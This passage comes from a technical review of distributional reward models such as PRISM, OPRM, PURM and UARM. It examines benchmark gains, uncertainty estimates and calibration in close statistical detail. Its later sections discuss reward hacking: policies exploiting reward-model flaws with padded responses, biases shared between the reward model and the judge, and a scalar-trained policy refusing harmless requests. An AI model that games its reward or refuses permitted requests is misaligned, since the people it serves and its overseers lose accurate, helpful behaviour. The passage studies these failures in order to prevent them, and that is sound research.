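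Those averages combine the effects of the backbone, the data and the method. To isolate the method, the OPRM paper replaces OPRM's loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model. Accuracy falls by 1.1 to 2.1 points, depending on the benchmark. Shrinking the backbone from 32 billion to 7 billion parameters lowers OPRM's average by 3.9 points. A larger backbone doesn't always help, though, since the 72-billion-parameter version averages 67.6.

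A second experiment uses the 7-billion-parameter backbone to judge role-play responses. The test has 500 questions with five to ten responses each. The overall score averages four measures, including how often the model gives its highest score to a good response.

| Method | Role-play data only | Role-play and general data |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 64.2 | 67.9 |
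| OPRM | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| OPRM with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

OPRM beats plain Bradley-Terry by 0.8 points on the smaller dataset and 1.8 on the larger one. Adding a margin to the Bradley-Terry loss, so that training aims for a particular gap between the two scores, reduces OPRM's lead to 0.1 or 0.2 points. Adding general preference pairs improves every method's accuracy by 2.8 to 4.8 points, more than OPRM gains over plain Bradley-Terry on either dataset.

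The quality labels raise OPRM's score by 1.1 points on the smaller dataset and 2.1 on the larger. As with anchor labels, some of that gain may come simply from the extra information.

### How much the training data matters

These differences are small compared with the lead of the scalar model in the last row of the diffusion model's comparison table. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model that gives each response a single number, averages 76.9, more than ten points above every distributional model of similar size in the table, including the diffusion model. LDL-Reward, a distributional model with 27 billion parameters, averages 67.0.

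Wang and colleagues mark the Skywork model as not directly comparable, and they are right that its results are weak evidence on whether a scalar head is better than a diffusion head. They trained their own model on a few hundred thousand open examples, whereas they say industrial reward models use tens of millions of curated preferences. A fair test would train both heads on the same data.

The result does show that the scalar head isn't what holds most reward models back on these benchmarks. The same developers' scalar model from 2024, also with eight billion parameters, averages 64.8. Their public preference dataset from that time had about 80,000 pairs. The newer model gains 12.1 points while still giving each response one score. The base model also changed, from Llama 3.1 to Qwen3, so the gain can't all be credited to data. But data and base model together made several times as much difference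 as the changes of head in the better-controlled comparisons:

| Change | Kept the same | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry to OPRM | 32B backbone and data | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| Bradley-Terry to OPRM | 7B backbone and data | 0.8 to 1.8 |
| ArmoRM's head to a diffusion head | Encoder and data, as reported | 3.9, or about 2.6 with matching RMB scores |
| General preference pairs added | 7B backbone and Bradley-Terry loss | 2.8 |
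| Skywork's 2024 model to its 2025 model | Scalar output and 8B size | 12.1 |

The rows use different benchmarks, so the gains aren't directly comparable. Gaining a point is harder on a test where most models score 90% than on one where they score 60%. Still, a developer with a limited budget who wants higher benchmark accuracy should probably improve the preference data and the base model before replacing a scalar head.

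These benchmarks also test only part of what a mixture can do. Most of their pairs have one accepted answer, and accuracy doesn't measure how well a model predicts how evenly annotators split. RPR comes closest to testing whether a model can apply several standards, but it states the standard in the prompt. A mixture could therefore be worth building for its probabilities or uncertainty estimates even if it never improved accuracy.

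Developers can combine a mixture head with better data. Zhou and colleagues did this by building PRISM on the Skywork-Reward-V2 backbone, but they report results for that version only on RPR and HelpSteer, not on RewardBench or RM-Bench. They also give no scores for the backbone's original scalar head. Running both heads on all four tests would show whether a mixture still helps when it replaces a strong scalar head.

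## Testing what the predicted variance measures

The variance of PRISM's Gaussians would be useful if it showed when the reward model is unreliable, even if the Gaussians add little to accuracy. Zhou and colleagues call this variance "epistemic uncertainty" and expect it to be high on unfamiliar prompts, which would make it a measure of model uncertainty. But PRISM learns its variance the same way other models learn label uncertainty, and the only direct test in the PRISM paper doesn't show that the variance measures anything else.

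### Why unfamiliar prompts need not raise the variance

In training, an expert's variance rises when a label contradicts its prediction and falls when a label agrees. Both changes come from training pairs, so the loss doesn't require a high variance on prompts unlike those in the training data. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich framework for comparing uncertainty estimates in reward models, classifies predicted Gaussian variances as aleatoric uncertainty, meaning uncertainty in the labels. Each PRISM expert predicts a variance of this kind.

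Each standard deviation increases with a weighted sum of the backbone's features, so it can't rise in every direction away from the training data. If it rises in one direction, it falls in the opposite one. If a feature never appeared in training, its weight still reflects its random starting value, so the standard deviation depends partly on the random seed.

Only model uncertainty should keep shrinking as relevant training data is added. A builder can test whether PRISM's variance does this by training the head twice, once without any coding pairs and once with them, and comparing its variance on held-out coding pairs. If the variance measures model uncertainty, it should be clearly higher when the head was trained without coding pairs. Both runs use the same test pairs, so differences in topic, length or difficulty can't explain the result.

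### The 25% rise on RewardBench

Zhou and colleagues found that PRISM's average uncertainty was 25.28% higher on RewardBench, which they count as unfamiliar, than on HelpSteer2, which they count as familiar. They take this as evidence that PRISM becomes more cautious on unfamiliar prompts. But the datasets also differ in topic, difficulty and type of response, and any of these could change the variance.

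An average rise of this size could also come from noise. PRISM's standard deviations have a floor of 0.3, and near the floor they can rise much further than they can fall. Suppose the raw output behind the standard deviation is −4.5 on familiar responses, which gives a standard deviation of 0.35. Suppose also that the raw output is 1.7 higher on half of the unfamiliar responses and 1.7 lower on the rest. Their standard deviations are then 0.57 and 0.31. The average is 0.44, a 25% rise, although half of the unfamiliar responses have a lower standard deviation than the familiar ones.

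A rise from 0.35 to 0.44 would also have little effect. With a mean gap of 1, it lowers the predicted preference from 72.2% to 71.7% under the formula used to train the experts, and from 98% to 95% under the one used to train the router.

Zhou and colleagues don't report whether PRISM makes more errors when its predicted variance is higher. Its average variance is higher on RewardBench, where it gets about 8% of pairs wrong, than on HelpSteer2, where it gets about 21% wrong. The variance could still measure model uncertainty, because many HelpSteer2 errors may come from noisy labels on familiar material. But the comparison is evidence against using the variance as a general reliability gate, since that would give less weight to the dataset that PRISM judges better.

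It is also unclear what was averaged, because the paper gives no formula for the quantity it calls "mix uncertainty". If that quantity includes the spread between the experts' means, each expert's arbitrary offset could account for some of the difference between datasets.

### Calibration and error rates

A builder should first check whether the preference probabilities are calibrated, which means that responses with a predicted 70% chance of winning do win about 70% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, the builder sorts the predictions into bins and compares each bin's average prediction with the actual win rate:

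ECE = Σₘ (share of predictions in bin m) · |win rate in bin m − average prediction in bin m|

Suppose one bin holds 60% of the predictions, which average 60% and come true 58% of the time, and a second bin holds the other 40%, which average 90% and come true 80% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.052. *RewardUQ* counts every pair in both orders because preference datasets list the chosen response first, and counting only that order would make the win rate 100% in every bin. With both orders included, a model that always predicts 50% has an ECE of zero, so a low ECE means little without good accuracy.

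PRISM needs this check because its two training stages can give 72% and 99% for the same expert's preference. If annotators agree with the expert 72% of the time, the 99% figure is badly overconfident. Averaging over experts that disagree can lower the prediction, but nothing ensures that it does so by the right amount. The check should test the probability that the policy will receive as its reward.

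A scalar head can also be well calibrated, so good calibration doesn't show that the variance is useful. The next check is to sort held-out pairs with similar mean gaps by predicted variance and see whether the error rate rises with it. The gaps need to be similar because reward models make more mistakes when two scores are close. A simpler check is to replace all of PRISM's standard deviations with their average. If the resulting probabilities predict errors just as well, the individual standard deviations add nothing to error prediction.

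### Rejecting the least certain decisions

If an uncertainty estimate identifies likely errors, accuracy should rise when the reward model declines to judge its least certain cases. Wang and colleagues ran this test on their diffusion reward model, which draws many possible scores for each response. For a pair, they estimate the probability p that one response's score is higher than the other's and define

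uncertainty = 1 − |2p − 1|

The uncertainty is 1 when p is 50% and 0.2 when p is 90% or 10%. When the model has to pick the best of several responses, the uncertainty is the probability that the runner-up's score is higher than the winner's.

The table shows accuracy before and after rejecting the most uncertain 30% of decisions. The first five rows are from PPE Correctness, where every problem has a checkable answer and the model picks the best of several responses. The rest are from RMB, the helpfulness and harmlessness benchmark.

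| Test | All decisions | Most certain 70% | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 44.7% | 48.3% | 3.6 |
| MATH | 50.8% | 57.0% | 6.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 60.9% | 62.9% | 1.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62.9% | 64.3% | 1.4 |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 69.4% | 70.4% | 1.0 |
| RMB helpfulness, best of several | 65.7% | 72.2% | 6.5 |
| RMB harmlessness, best of several | 61.2% | 68.2% | 7.0 |
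| RMB helpfulness, pairs | 80.8% | 88.1% | 7.3 |
| RMB harmlessness, pairs | 74.0% | 78.5% | 4.6 |

The estimate helps identify likely errors. On RMB's helpfulness pairs, the model was wrong on 36% of the rejected cases and 12% of the rest. The average gain on PPE Correctness is 2.8 points, but gains vary by task. Each task has about 512 prompts, so rejecting 30% at random would typically change its accuracy by about 1.4 points. The three smallest gains could therefore be due to chance. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy was higher after rejecting 20% than after rejecting 30%.

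Wang and colleagues say these results show that the distribution contains information about reliability beyond the mean. To establish that, they would need to compare their results with those from rejecting the decisions where the mean scores are closest, which any scalar model can do. Suppose a scalar model is perfectly calibrated and its confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Its accuracy would be 75%, and rejecting the least confident 30% of decisions would raise it to 82.5%. This 7.5-point gain is larger than any in the table and doesn't use predicted variance.

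The rejection test also doesn't separate label uncertainty from model uncertainty. Pairs that annotators disagree on produce many apparent errors because a different annotator might have chosen the other response. On PPE Correctness, where annotators' tastes don't affect the answer, the average gain is less than half the gain on either of RMB's best-of-several tests. This would make sense if the diffusion model's spread mainly reflected disagreement between annotators, but the benchmarks also differ in subject and number of responses.

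The predicted spread helps much less when the model has to judge every case. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each response's mean, the penalty used earlier, adds at most 0.4 points of accuracy. If two responses have standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.8, this penalty changes their order only when their means are less than 0.08 apart. The model's overall PPE Correctness score had a standard deviation of 0.10 points across ten random seeds, so the gains of 0.06 to 0.18 points on that benchmark are hard to distinguish from sampling noise.

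### Comparison with repeated human ratings

Repeated ratings test label uncertainty directly. HelpSteer2's repeated helpfulness ratings form separate clusters for 28.2% of examples and span at least two points for 43.5%, as Wang and colleagues found. The figures for correctness are almost the same, at 27.8% and 42.0%. Correctness should depend less on taste, so some of this disagreement probably comes from annotators' mistakes, which a reward model shouldn't treat as differences in values.

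Such clusters can also arise by chance. Suppose people give ratings of 0 to 4 with probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20%, 35% and 30%, a distribution with a single peak. Three independent ratings would span at least two points 58% of the time, and 41% of the time they would skip at least one rating between the lowest and the highest.

Wang and colleagues then compared the diffusion model's scores with the human ratings using two main measures. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance probability has to move along the rating scale to turn one distribution into the other. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence measures how little the two distributions overlap. Lower values on both measures mean a closer match.

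| Prediction | Helpfulness, Wasserstein | Helpfulness, JS | Correctness, Wasserstein | Correctness, JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.846 | 0.251 |
| Overall rating frequencies, used for every response | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.019 | 0.224 |
| One Gaussian, used for every response | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.024 | 0.252 |
| A single score | 1.032 | 0.254 | 0.995 | 0.415 |

The diffusion model is best on both measures for helpfulness. For correctness, it has the lowest Wasserstein distance, but using the overall rating frequencies for every response gives a lower JS divergence. The single-score row may contain a copying error, because its helpfulness figures are identical to those in the Gaussian row above it.

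These results show that the model adapts its predictions to each response, but not that it needs several peaks, because the comparison lacks a single Gaussian centred on each response's own predicted mean. That baseline would also adapt to each response, but with only one peak.

The number of peaks rises to some extent with human disagreement. For helpfulness, the model's outputs are multimodal, meaning that they fall into separate regions of the rating scale, in 37.6% of cases where the human ratings are within one point of each other. This rises to 55.5% when the ratings span at least two points and 63.2% when they include both low and high ratings. For correctness, the figures are 37.6%, 54.7% and 62.0%.

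This is too weak to identify contested responses reliably. Combining the helpfulness figures with the share of examples at each level of disagreement implies that about 47% of the multimodal outputs are for responses whose human ratings differ by at most one point. Some of these may not be false alarms, because a few similar ratings could hide a wider disagreement. But a developer who asked users for clarification whenever the output was multimodal would often ask when the available ratings showed little disagreement.

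The strong guidance may also distort the shape of the outputs, but weakening it from 7 to 1 lowers accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 65.6% to 57.6%. Increasing the denoising steps from 10 to 100 lowers accuracy to 49.4%, although more steps should normally follow the learned process more closely. The settings that rank responses best may therefore not best represent the learned distribution.

Zhou and colleagues report no comparison with repeated ratings, but PRISM can be tested in the same way. If its experts represent subjective preferences, their predictions should differ most on pairs that divide annotators. If the variance within each expert also tracks annotators' disagreement, but doesn't fall when a missing topic is added back to the training data, it measures label uncertainty.

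### Ensembles as a measure of model uncertainty

The reward models in an ensemble learn the same task from different random starting weights, and sometimes from different random samples of the data. Their predictions are similar where the training data determine the answer and spread out elsewhere, because the different starting weights still affect the result there. Adding relevant data reduces this spread, as it should for a measure of model uncertainty.

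PRISM's eight experts are supposed to learn different standards, so unlike the members of an ensemble, they should still disagree about a dark joke after unlimited training. To measure model uncertainty, a builder could train the whole PRISM head five times and compare the win probabilities across runs. Comparing expert 3 across runs wouldn't work, because its role can change with the random seed.

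The win probabilities then give a clean split. If p is one run's predicted probability for a pair, and p̄ is the average over runs,

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The left side is the total uncertainty about the label. On the right, the first term is label uncertainty and the second is model uncertainty. If all five runs give a pair 50%, the total is 0.25, all of it label uncertainty. If they give another pair 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the total is still 0.25, but 0.08 of it is model uncertainty. More labels could reduce the uncertainty about the second pair but not the first.

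Offsets can also distort ensembles by spreading out the raw scores of models that agree on every comparison. *RewardUQ* adds a training penalty that keeps each model's rewards near zero. Another penalty keeps each model's weights near their random starting values, so the models stay different where the data have little effect.

The main drawback of an ensemble of five complete reward models is that it takes about five times the computing and memory of one. Low-rank adapters, small sets of trainable weights added throughout a shared model, save memory, but each adapter still needs its own pass through the backbone. *RewardUQ* uses eight of them. It also has an ensemble that needs less computing because 20 small networks share one pass through a frozen backbone. With PRISM's vectors of 3,072 numbers, these networks would have about 8 million weights in total. But because they all receive the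 same vector, they can agree on a wrong score if that vector doesn't record what makes a response unusual.

A Bayesian linear head is cheaper still. It keeps one scalar head but estimates how precisely the training data determine its weights:

u(x, y) = √( h · H⁻¹h ), where H = Σ d dᵀ + λI

Here h is the response's vector, d is the difference between the vectors of the chosen and rejected responses in a training pair, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant. Suppose 100 training pairs differ by one unit in length, none differ in humour, and λ is 0.1. One unit of length contributes an uncertainty of 1/√100.1, or about 0.1, while one unit of humour contributes 1/√0.1, or about 3.2. An unfamiliar feature raises the uncertainty whether its value is positive or negative, unlike in PRISM's standard deviation head.

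When comparing two responses, a builder should replace h with the difference between their vectors. This cancels out features that the responses share, such as the topic of the prompt, which can have high uncertainty only because they never differ within a training pair.

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, apply a similar method to the roughly 512 weights in the last layer of a trained reward model, without changing the original training. They use the uncertainty to choose which comparisons people should label next. Early RLHF researchers chose comparisons by ensemble disagreement, which Cercola and colleagues call a crude approximation, and found that this sometimes made results worse. When Cercola and colleagues ran a test on a mathematical function, choosing comparisons by uncertainty alone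 was less efficient than giving equal weight to uncertainty and predicted quality.

### RewardUQ's comparison of methods

*RewardUQ* compares these two kinds of ensemble with the Bayesian linear head and Monte Carlo dropout, which repeatedly switches off random parts of a fine-tuned language model's last vector. It doesn't test models that predict a variance, such as PRISM. Each method gives every response a reward r and an uncertainty u, which form an interval from r − βu to r + βu. A prediction counts as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap.

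With rewards of 1.8 and 0.6, β = 2 and u = 0.2 for both responses, the intervals are 1.4 to 2.2 and 0.2 to 1.0. They don't overlap, so the prediction is confident. The gap between the rewards could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.0, which gives a preference probability between 60% and 88%. If u is 0.4, the intervals overlap and the probability range widens to between 40% and 94%.

A ranking score then combines accuracy with confidence:

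score = CT / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + 0.2w)

Here w is the accuracy, CT is the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and correct, and CF is the share on which it is confident and wrong. A model with 80% accuracy that is confident about everything scores 0.40. It scores 0.49 if it is confident on only 60 correct pairs and 8 wrong ones out of every 100, and zero if it is never confident.

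The researchers trained the methods on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench, using backbones from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it after training on UltraFeedback. The choice of backbone mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the backbone frozen did much better when it came from an existing reward model than from a general language model. With a general model, the adapters and dropout did better because they also change the backbone. Gains shrank as backbones grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

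Most methods had calibration errors below 0.10. The upper and lower limits on the preference probabilities were also usually well calibrated, with errors below 0.04, but this test is easier because it penalises a limit only when the actual preference rate falls outside it. Very wide intervals can therefore pass without being informative. The ensemble of small networks failed even this test when it used the largest general backbone, with a sharp rise in error.

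PRISM's backbone is a frozen reward model, so the Bayesian linear head and the small-network ensemble could use the same stored vectors, which makes them natural comparisons for its variance. The useful test would check whether PRISM's variance predicts errors on unfamiliar prompts better than either of them, and better than the mean gap alone. *RewardUQ* deliberately leaves out policy training, so its rankings don't show which estimate would best protect a policy from reward hacking.

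## Effects on policy training and reward hacking

Zhou and colleagues trained policies with PRISM to test whether its distribution protects against reward hacking. The policies trained with the full mixture scored highest on all three language models they tried. But most of the leads are small enough to be noise, and the scalar head lacked the baseline comparison that the mixture used.

### PRISM's policy experiment

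The experiment uses rubric-based reinforcement learning, in which each prompt comes with written criteria for a good answer. The prompts and baseline responses come from the General and STEM categories of HelpSteer3-Principle. Zhou and colleagues used the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 to expand the dataset's principles, such as clarity, into detailed rubrics. This produced about 10,000 training examples and 400 test examples, all separate from PRISM's training data. In the example they publish, the criteria also appear at the end of the prompt, so they are available to both the policy and the reward model.

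They trained three policies with GRPO: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. The batch size was 16, so one pass through the training examples takes about 625 steps. The four rewards use different parts of PRISM's output:

| Reward | Compares with the baseline response | Uses the router | Uses standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM-MoG (full mixture) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PRISM-Uniform | Yes | No | Yes |
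| PRISM-Weight | No | Yes | No |
| Single-BT (scalar head) | No | No | No |

DeepSeek-V3.2 also acted as the judge, comparing each policy's response with the baseline under the rubric and giving a score from −5 to 5, with positive scores favouring the policy. A score of 1 can mean the policy's response is better only in formatting, tone or style, so a win rate that counts every positive score can rise without any improvement in content. The judge's prompt always puts the policy's response before the baseline, so any bias towards the first response would shift all the win rates, though it shouldn't favour one reward over another.

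### The fall in the scalar policy's win rate

With the scalar head as the reward, the policy's win rate peaks early in training and then falls sharply, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as reward hacking. The full mixture gives the highest scores and stays stable. The weighted mean and the uniform mixture are also more stable than the scalar head, but they peak lower than the full mixture.

The choice of test prompts is unlikely to explain a sharp fall in win rate, since a win rate near 50% on 400 prompts has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. But evidence of reward hacking also requires the reward model's own score to rise as the win rate falls. The published curves show a "Score" and a win rate for each policy. The score is probably the judge's rating, because the four rewards have different scales and can't be compared directly. If so, the curves don't show whether the scalar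 reward was still rising when the win rate fell. Updates that are too large can also ruin a policy, but then the reward usually falls too. Plotting the reward beside the win rate would distinguish the two cases, and sample responses would show what the policy had learned to exploit.

Zhou and colleagues report no repeated runs, so it is unclear how often the scalar policy collapses. With another random seed, it might collapse later or not at all.

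### Arena-Hard v2.0 scores

Zhou and colleagues tested the policies on other tasks with Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers to difficult prompts with those of a reference model. A score of 20 means roughly that the model wins 20% of the time.

| Reward | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 3.75 | 6.55 | 20.2 |
| Weighted mean | 3.05 | 6.15 | 19.2 |
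| Uniform mixture | 2.75 | 5.0 | 18.7 |
| Scalar head | 2.3 | 4.05 | 19.1 |
| Before training | 1.2 | 2.55 | 12.7 |

The policies trained with the scalar head all score above their starting models. On Qwen3 4B, the scalar-head policy improves 85% as much as the full-mixture policy. This is surprising if its win rate really collapsed on the rubric task. Zhou and colleagues say they tested the "converged" policies but don't say how they chose the checkpoints. They may have tested the scalar-head policy before its performance fell, or its performance may have fallen much more on the rubric task than on Arena-Hard.

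If each prompt is a win or a loss, the standard error of the gap between two policies with win rates p and q is

standard error = √( (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / n )

where n is the number of prompts. The PRISM paper doesn't give n, so the table below assumes 500. The last column doesn't depend on that assumption. It gives the number of prompts at which each gap would reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for 95% confidence.

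| Policy | Full mixture compared with | Gap in points | Standard error with 500 prompts | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Scalar head | 1.45 | 1.08 | 1,100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weighted mean | 0.70 | 1.15 | 5,100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Uniform mixture | 1.00 | 1.12 | 2,400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar head | 2.50 | 1.41 | 620 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Weighted mean | 0.40 | 1.54 | 29,000 |
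| Llama 3.1 8B | Uniform mixture | 1.55 | 1.47 | 1,700 |
| Qwen3 4B | Scalar head | 1.1 | 2.51 | 10,000 |
| Qwen3 4B | Weighted mean | 1.0 | 2.52 | 12,000 |
| Qwen3 4B | Uniform mixture | 1.5 | 2.50 | 5,300 |

With 500 prompts, only three gaps exceed one standard error, and none reaches 1.96. With 750 prompts, only the lead over the scalar head on Llama 3.1 8B would pass that threshold.

These errors may be somewhat too large, because all the policies answer the same prompts and probably often win on the same ones. If the correlation between two policies' results were 0.5, the standard errors would shrink by 29%. The lead over the scalar head would then be 2.5 standard errors on Llama 3.1 8B and 1.9 on Llama 3.2 3B, but the lead over the weighted mean would still be less than one standard error on every policy. The consistent order is also some evidence of a difference. Combining the three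 policies as if they were independent tests puts the full mixture about 2.0 standard errors ahead of the scalar head, 1.5 ahead of the uniform mixture and 0.7 ahead of the weighted mean. None of these figures includes the variation between training runs.

Zhou and colleagues use the small lead over the weighted mean to argue that uncertainty information is "essential for effective optimization". But the weighted mean, which keeps the router and discards the standard deviations, does almost as well. It also scores slightly above the uniform mixture, which has the distribution without the router, on all three policies. Those gaps are within the noise too, but they give no sign that the standard deviations matter more than the router.

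### What the scalar head was missing

Zhou and colleagues compute the full mixture's reward by comparing each response with a baseline and then limiting the result with a tanh function. They describe neither step for the scalar head or the weighted mean. The full mixture therefore differs from the scalar head in at least five ways: the baseline comparison, the tanh limit, the eight experts, the router with its context-labelled training pairs, and the standard deviations. Any of these differences could have made training more stable.

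Capping the reward can reduce reward hacking even when the reward model outputs a single score rather than a distribution. Suppose a scalar head scores four responses to a prompt 1, 2, 3 and 12, and the last is a padded response that exploits a flaw in the head. GRPO gives them advantages of −0.80, −0.57, −0.34 and 1.71, so the policy learns to avoid even the best honest response. If the reward is instead the scalar head's probability that each response beats a baseline response with a score of 2, the advantages are −1.31, −0.46, 0.39 and 1.38. The padded response still has the largest advantage, but the policy now learns to favour the best honest response too. Fu and colleagues call this method Preference as Reward.

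The learned standard deviations may have contributed little. If a response's mean is 0.5 above the baseline's and both standard deviations are 0.35 (within the range of PRISM's averages on its test sets), the response's win probability is 84%. Raising its standard deviation to 0.45 lowers this to 81%, the same effect as lowering its mean by 0.07. The standard deviations would matter more if the policy found responses with much higher predicted variance, but the PRISM paper doesn't report the variance during policy training.

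Zhou and colleagues also credit gradient gating, but the gate operates only while the reward model is training. The weighted mean uses the same trained experts, so it gets the same benefit. Gating therefore can't explain why the full mixture does better.

The uniform mixture uses the baseline comparison but scores 0.4 points below the scalar head on Qwen3 4B, which is some evidence that the comparison isn't enough by itself. However, the difference is well within the noise, and giving all eight experts equal weight may have cancelled out a benefit from the baseline, so this result can't replace a scalar control.

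### An experiment to separate the causes

A better experiment would add one feature at a time:

| Reward | What it adds to the row above |
|---|---|
| Raw scalar score | – |
| Scalar win probability against the baseline | The baseline comparison and a bounded curve |
| Win probability from PRISM's weighted means | The experts and the router |
| Mixture win probability with one fixed standard deviation | Separate preferences for each expert |
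| Full mixture win probability | Learned standard deviations |

If training on the scalar win probability produced policies as good as those trained on the full mixture, a developer could get the benefit from an ordinary reward model. If the results in the last row were clearly better than those in the row above, the learned standard deviations would be responsible.

The researchers should train the scalar head on the same pairs as PRISM, including the context-labelled ones, because the policy prompts contain criteria that PRISM's router has learned to use. They should rescale the score gaps so that each reward's curve is about equally steep for typical responses. Otherwise one reward might do better only because its curve is flat less often. PRISM's two published reward formulas differ, so the researchers should confirm which one the code uses and include it as an extra row if it isn't a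 win probability.

Training one policy five times with each reward would take 25 runs. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of 0.63 from training variation. That is small enough to detect a gap of 1.45 if the benchmark has enough prompts. The researchers should choose checkpoints by a rule fixed in advance. If they compare only the final checkpoints, a reward whose results peak early will look worse than it would to a developer who stops training at the peak.

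The judge should also be a different model from the one that wrote the rubrics. PRISM's training didn't use DeepSeek-V3.2's scores, so the policies weren't directly optimised for the judge's scores. But the reward model and the judge may both favour long or heavily formatted answers, and a policy that exploits a shared bias scores higher on both. Human ratings of a few hundred responses, in randomised order, would help to reveal this.

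### PURM's uncertainty penalty

PURM, the model with a single Gaussian for each response, provides more direct evidence that predicted uncertainty can delay reward hacking. Sun, Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-3B policy with PPO and subtracted a penalty from the reward:

reward = predicted mean − λ · uncertainty

To detect hacking, they trained the reward models on half of their preference data and a separate judge on the other half, and treated the judge's score as the true reward. Hacking began after about 1,500 steps with the scalar model and about 3,000 with PURM. PURM also reached the highest true reward of the methods they compared. In two examples, the policy trained with the scalar model refused harmless requests that the PURM policy answered.

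The penalty accounts for most of this benefit. With λ = 0, PURM was only slightly better than the scalar model, so learning a Gaussian helped little when its spread didn't affect the reward. PURM did best with λ = 10. The scalar model had no comparable setting to tune, which gives PURM some advantage if the researchers chose λ using the same judge.

The penalty may also work for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. Fang and colleagues found that a Gaussian trained only on pairs predicts standard deviations that closely follow its means. Subtracting such a standard deviation could mostly shrink the gaps between rewards, which would slow the policy's drift and delay hacking. To check this, a researcher could shuffle the uncertainties among responses with similar means and lengths. If the shuffled penalty delayed hacking just as long, the delay wouldn't depend on the uncertainty of individual responses.

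The judge can reveal only some kinds of reward hacking. It was trained on different pairs, so it can detect when the policy exploits quirks in the reward model's half of the data. But a bias throughout the dataset, such as annotators favouring long answers, would affect both the reward model and the judge, and the policy could exploit it for thousands of steps while the "true" reward kept rising. The delay from 1,500 to 3,000 steps is therefore evidence only about errors specific to one half of the data. Testing for shared biases would require a judge trained on independent data.

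### The diffusion model's average as a reward

Wang and colleagues compared their diffusion reward model with two models that output a single score, FsfairX and ArmoRM. They trained each policy from Tulu3-8B-SFT, using PPO on 62,880 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. One pass through the prompts took 131 rounds of generating responses and updating the policy. GPT-4.1 judged the trained policies' responses on Arena-Hard v2 and on MT-Bench, which tests multi-turn conversation.

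| Reward model | Arena-Hard v2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.0 | 59.4 |
| ArmoRM | 1.0 | 71.5 |
| FsfairX | 1.3 | 73.6 |
| Diffusion model | 2.0 | 74.8 |

The Arena-Hard scores are too low to distinguish the policies reliably. If the benchmark has 500 prompts, the diffusion policy won about 10 comparisons, the FsfairX policy six or seven, and the ArmoRM policy five. With that many prompts, the diffusion policy's 0.7-point lead over the FsfairX policy has a standard error of 0.8 points. On MT-Bench, the FsfairX policy improves on the starting model by 92% as much as the diffusion policy does. Wang and colleagues report only one result for each reward model, so the remaining difference could be due to variation between training runs.

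The experiment also doesn't test whether a policy benefits from a reward distribution. The diffusion model draws 32 samples for each of 19 attributes, and Wang and colleagues average them all into one number for PPO. Two responses with the same average get the same reward, however different their spreads. The result could show that a diffusion head learns a better average, but ArmoRM combines its attribute scores differently, which could also explain the result. A fairer control would train an ordinary head to predict the same 19 attributes and average them equally.

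The shared PPO settings may also suit some rewards better than others. Wang and colleagues limit each change in the PPO critic's predictions to 0.5. This limit has little effect if rewards vary by less than 1, but it slows the critic's learning if they vary by 5 or 10. Rescaling all three rewards to the same spread would remove this difference.

GPT-4.1 may favor some of the same styles as the diffusion model. UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from AI feedback, supplies about 240,000 of the diffusion model's 569,000 training examples. If language models rate certain styles higher than people do, a policy that learns those styles will score well with a language-model judge. ArmoRM was trained on the same data, so this bias is more likely to affect the comparison with FsfairX than the one with ArmoRM. The results don't include scores from during training, so they can't show whether any of the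 three rewards led to hacking.

### UARM's weighted advantages

PURM uses uncertainty to change the reward, but a developer can instead use it to change the weight of each response's update. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose UARM, which does this for GRPO. Their reward model predicts quantiles of a response's rating and uses the median as the reward. They then choose intervals wide enough to cover 90% of the ratings in a held-out set, a technique called conformal prediction. A wide interval means the reward is uncertain.

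UARM converts the interval widths into noise variances and subtracts their average from the variance of the group's rewards. The remainder, which can't fall below zero, is the signal variance. The advantage becomes

advantage of response i = signal / (signal + noiseᵢ) · (rᵢ − μ) / √signal

where μ is the ordinary mean of the group's rewards. The first factor is close to 1 for a confident reward and close to 0 for a very uncertain one.

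Pan and colleagues illustrate the method with a request for a brief, practical tip. The reward model scores a concise response 8 and a padded one 20, and the mean of the group of four is 9. Ordinary GRPO gives the concise response an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one 1.66. If the noise variance is 100 for the padded response and 4 for each of the others, the average noise variance is 28. Subtracting this from the group's variance of about 44 leaves a signal variance of 16. The padded response's advantage then falls to 0.38, as intended, but the concise response's advantage also falls, to −0.20. The policy still learns to avoid the concise response because the padded score still raises the mean. Applying the same reliability weights to the mean would lower it to about 6.1, which would put the concise response above average.

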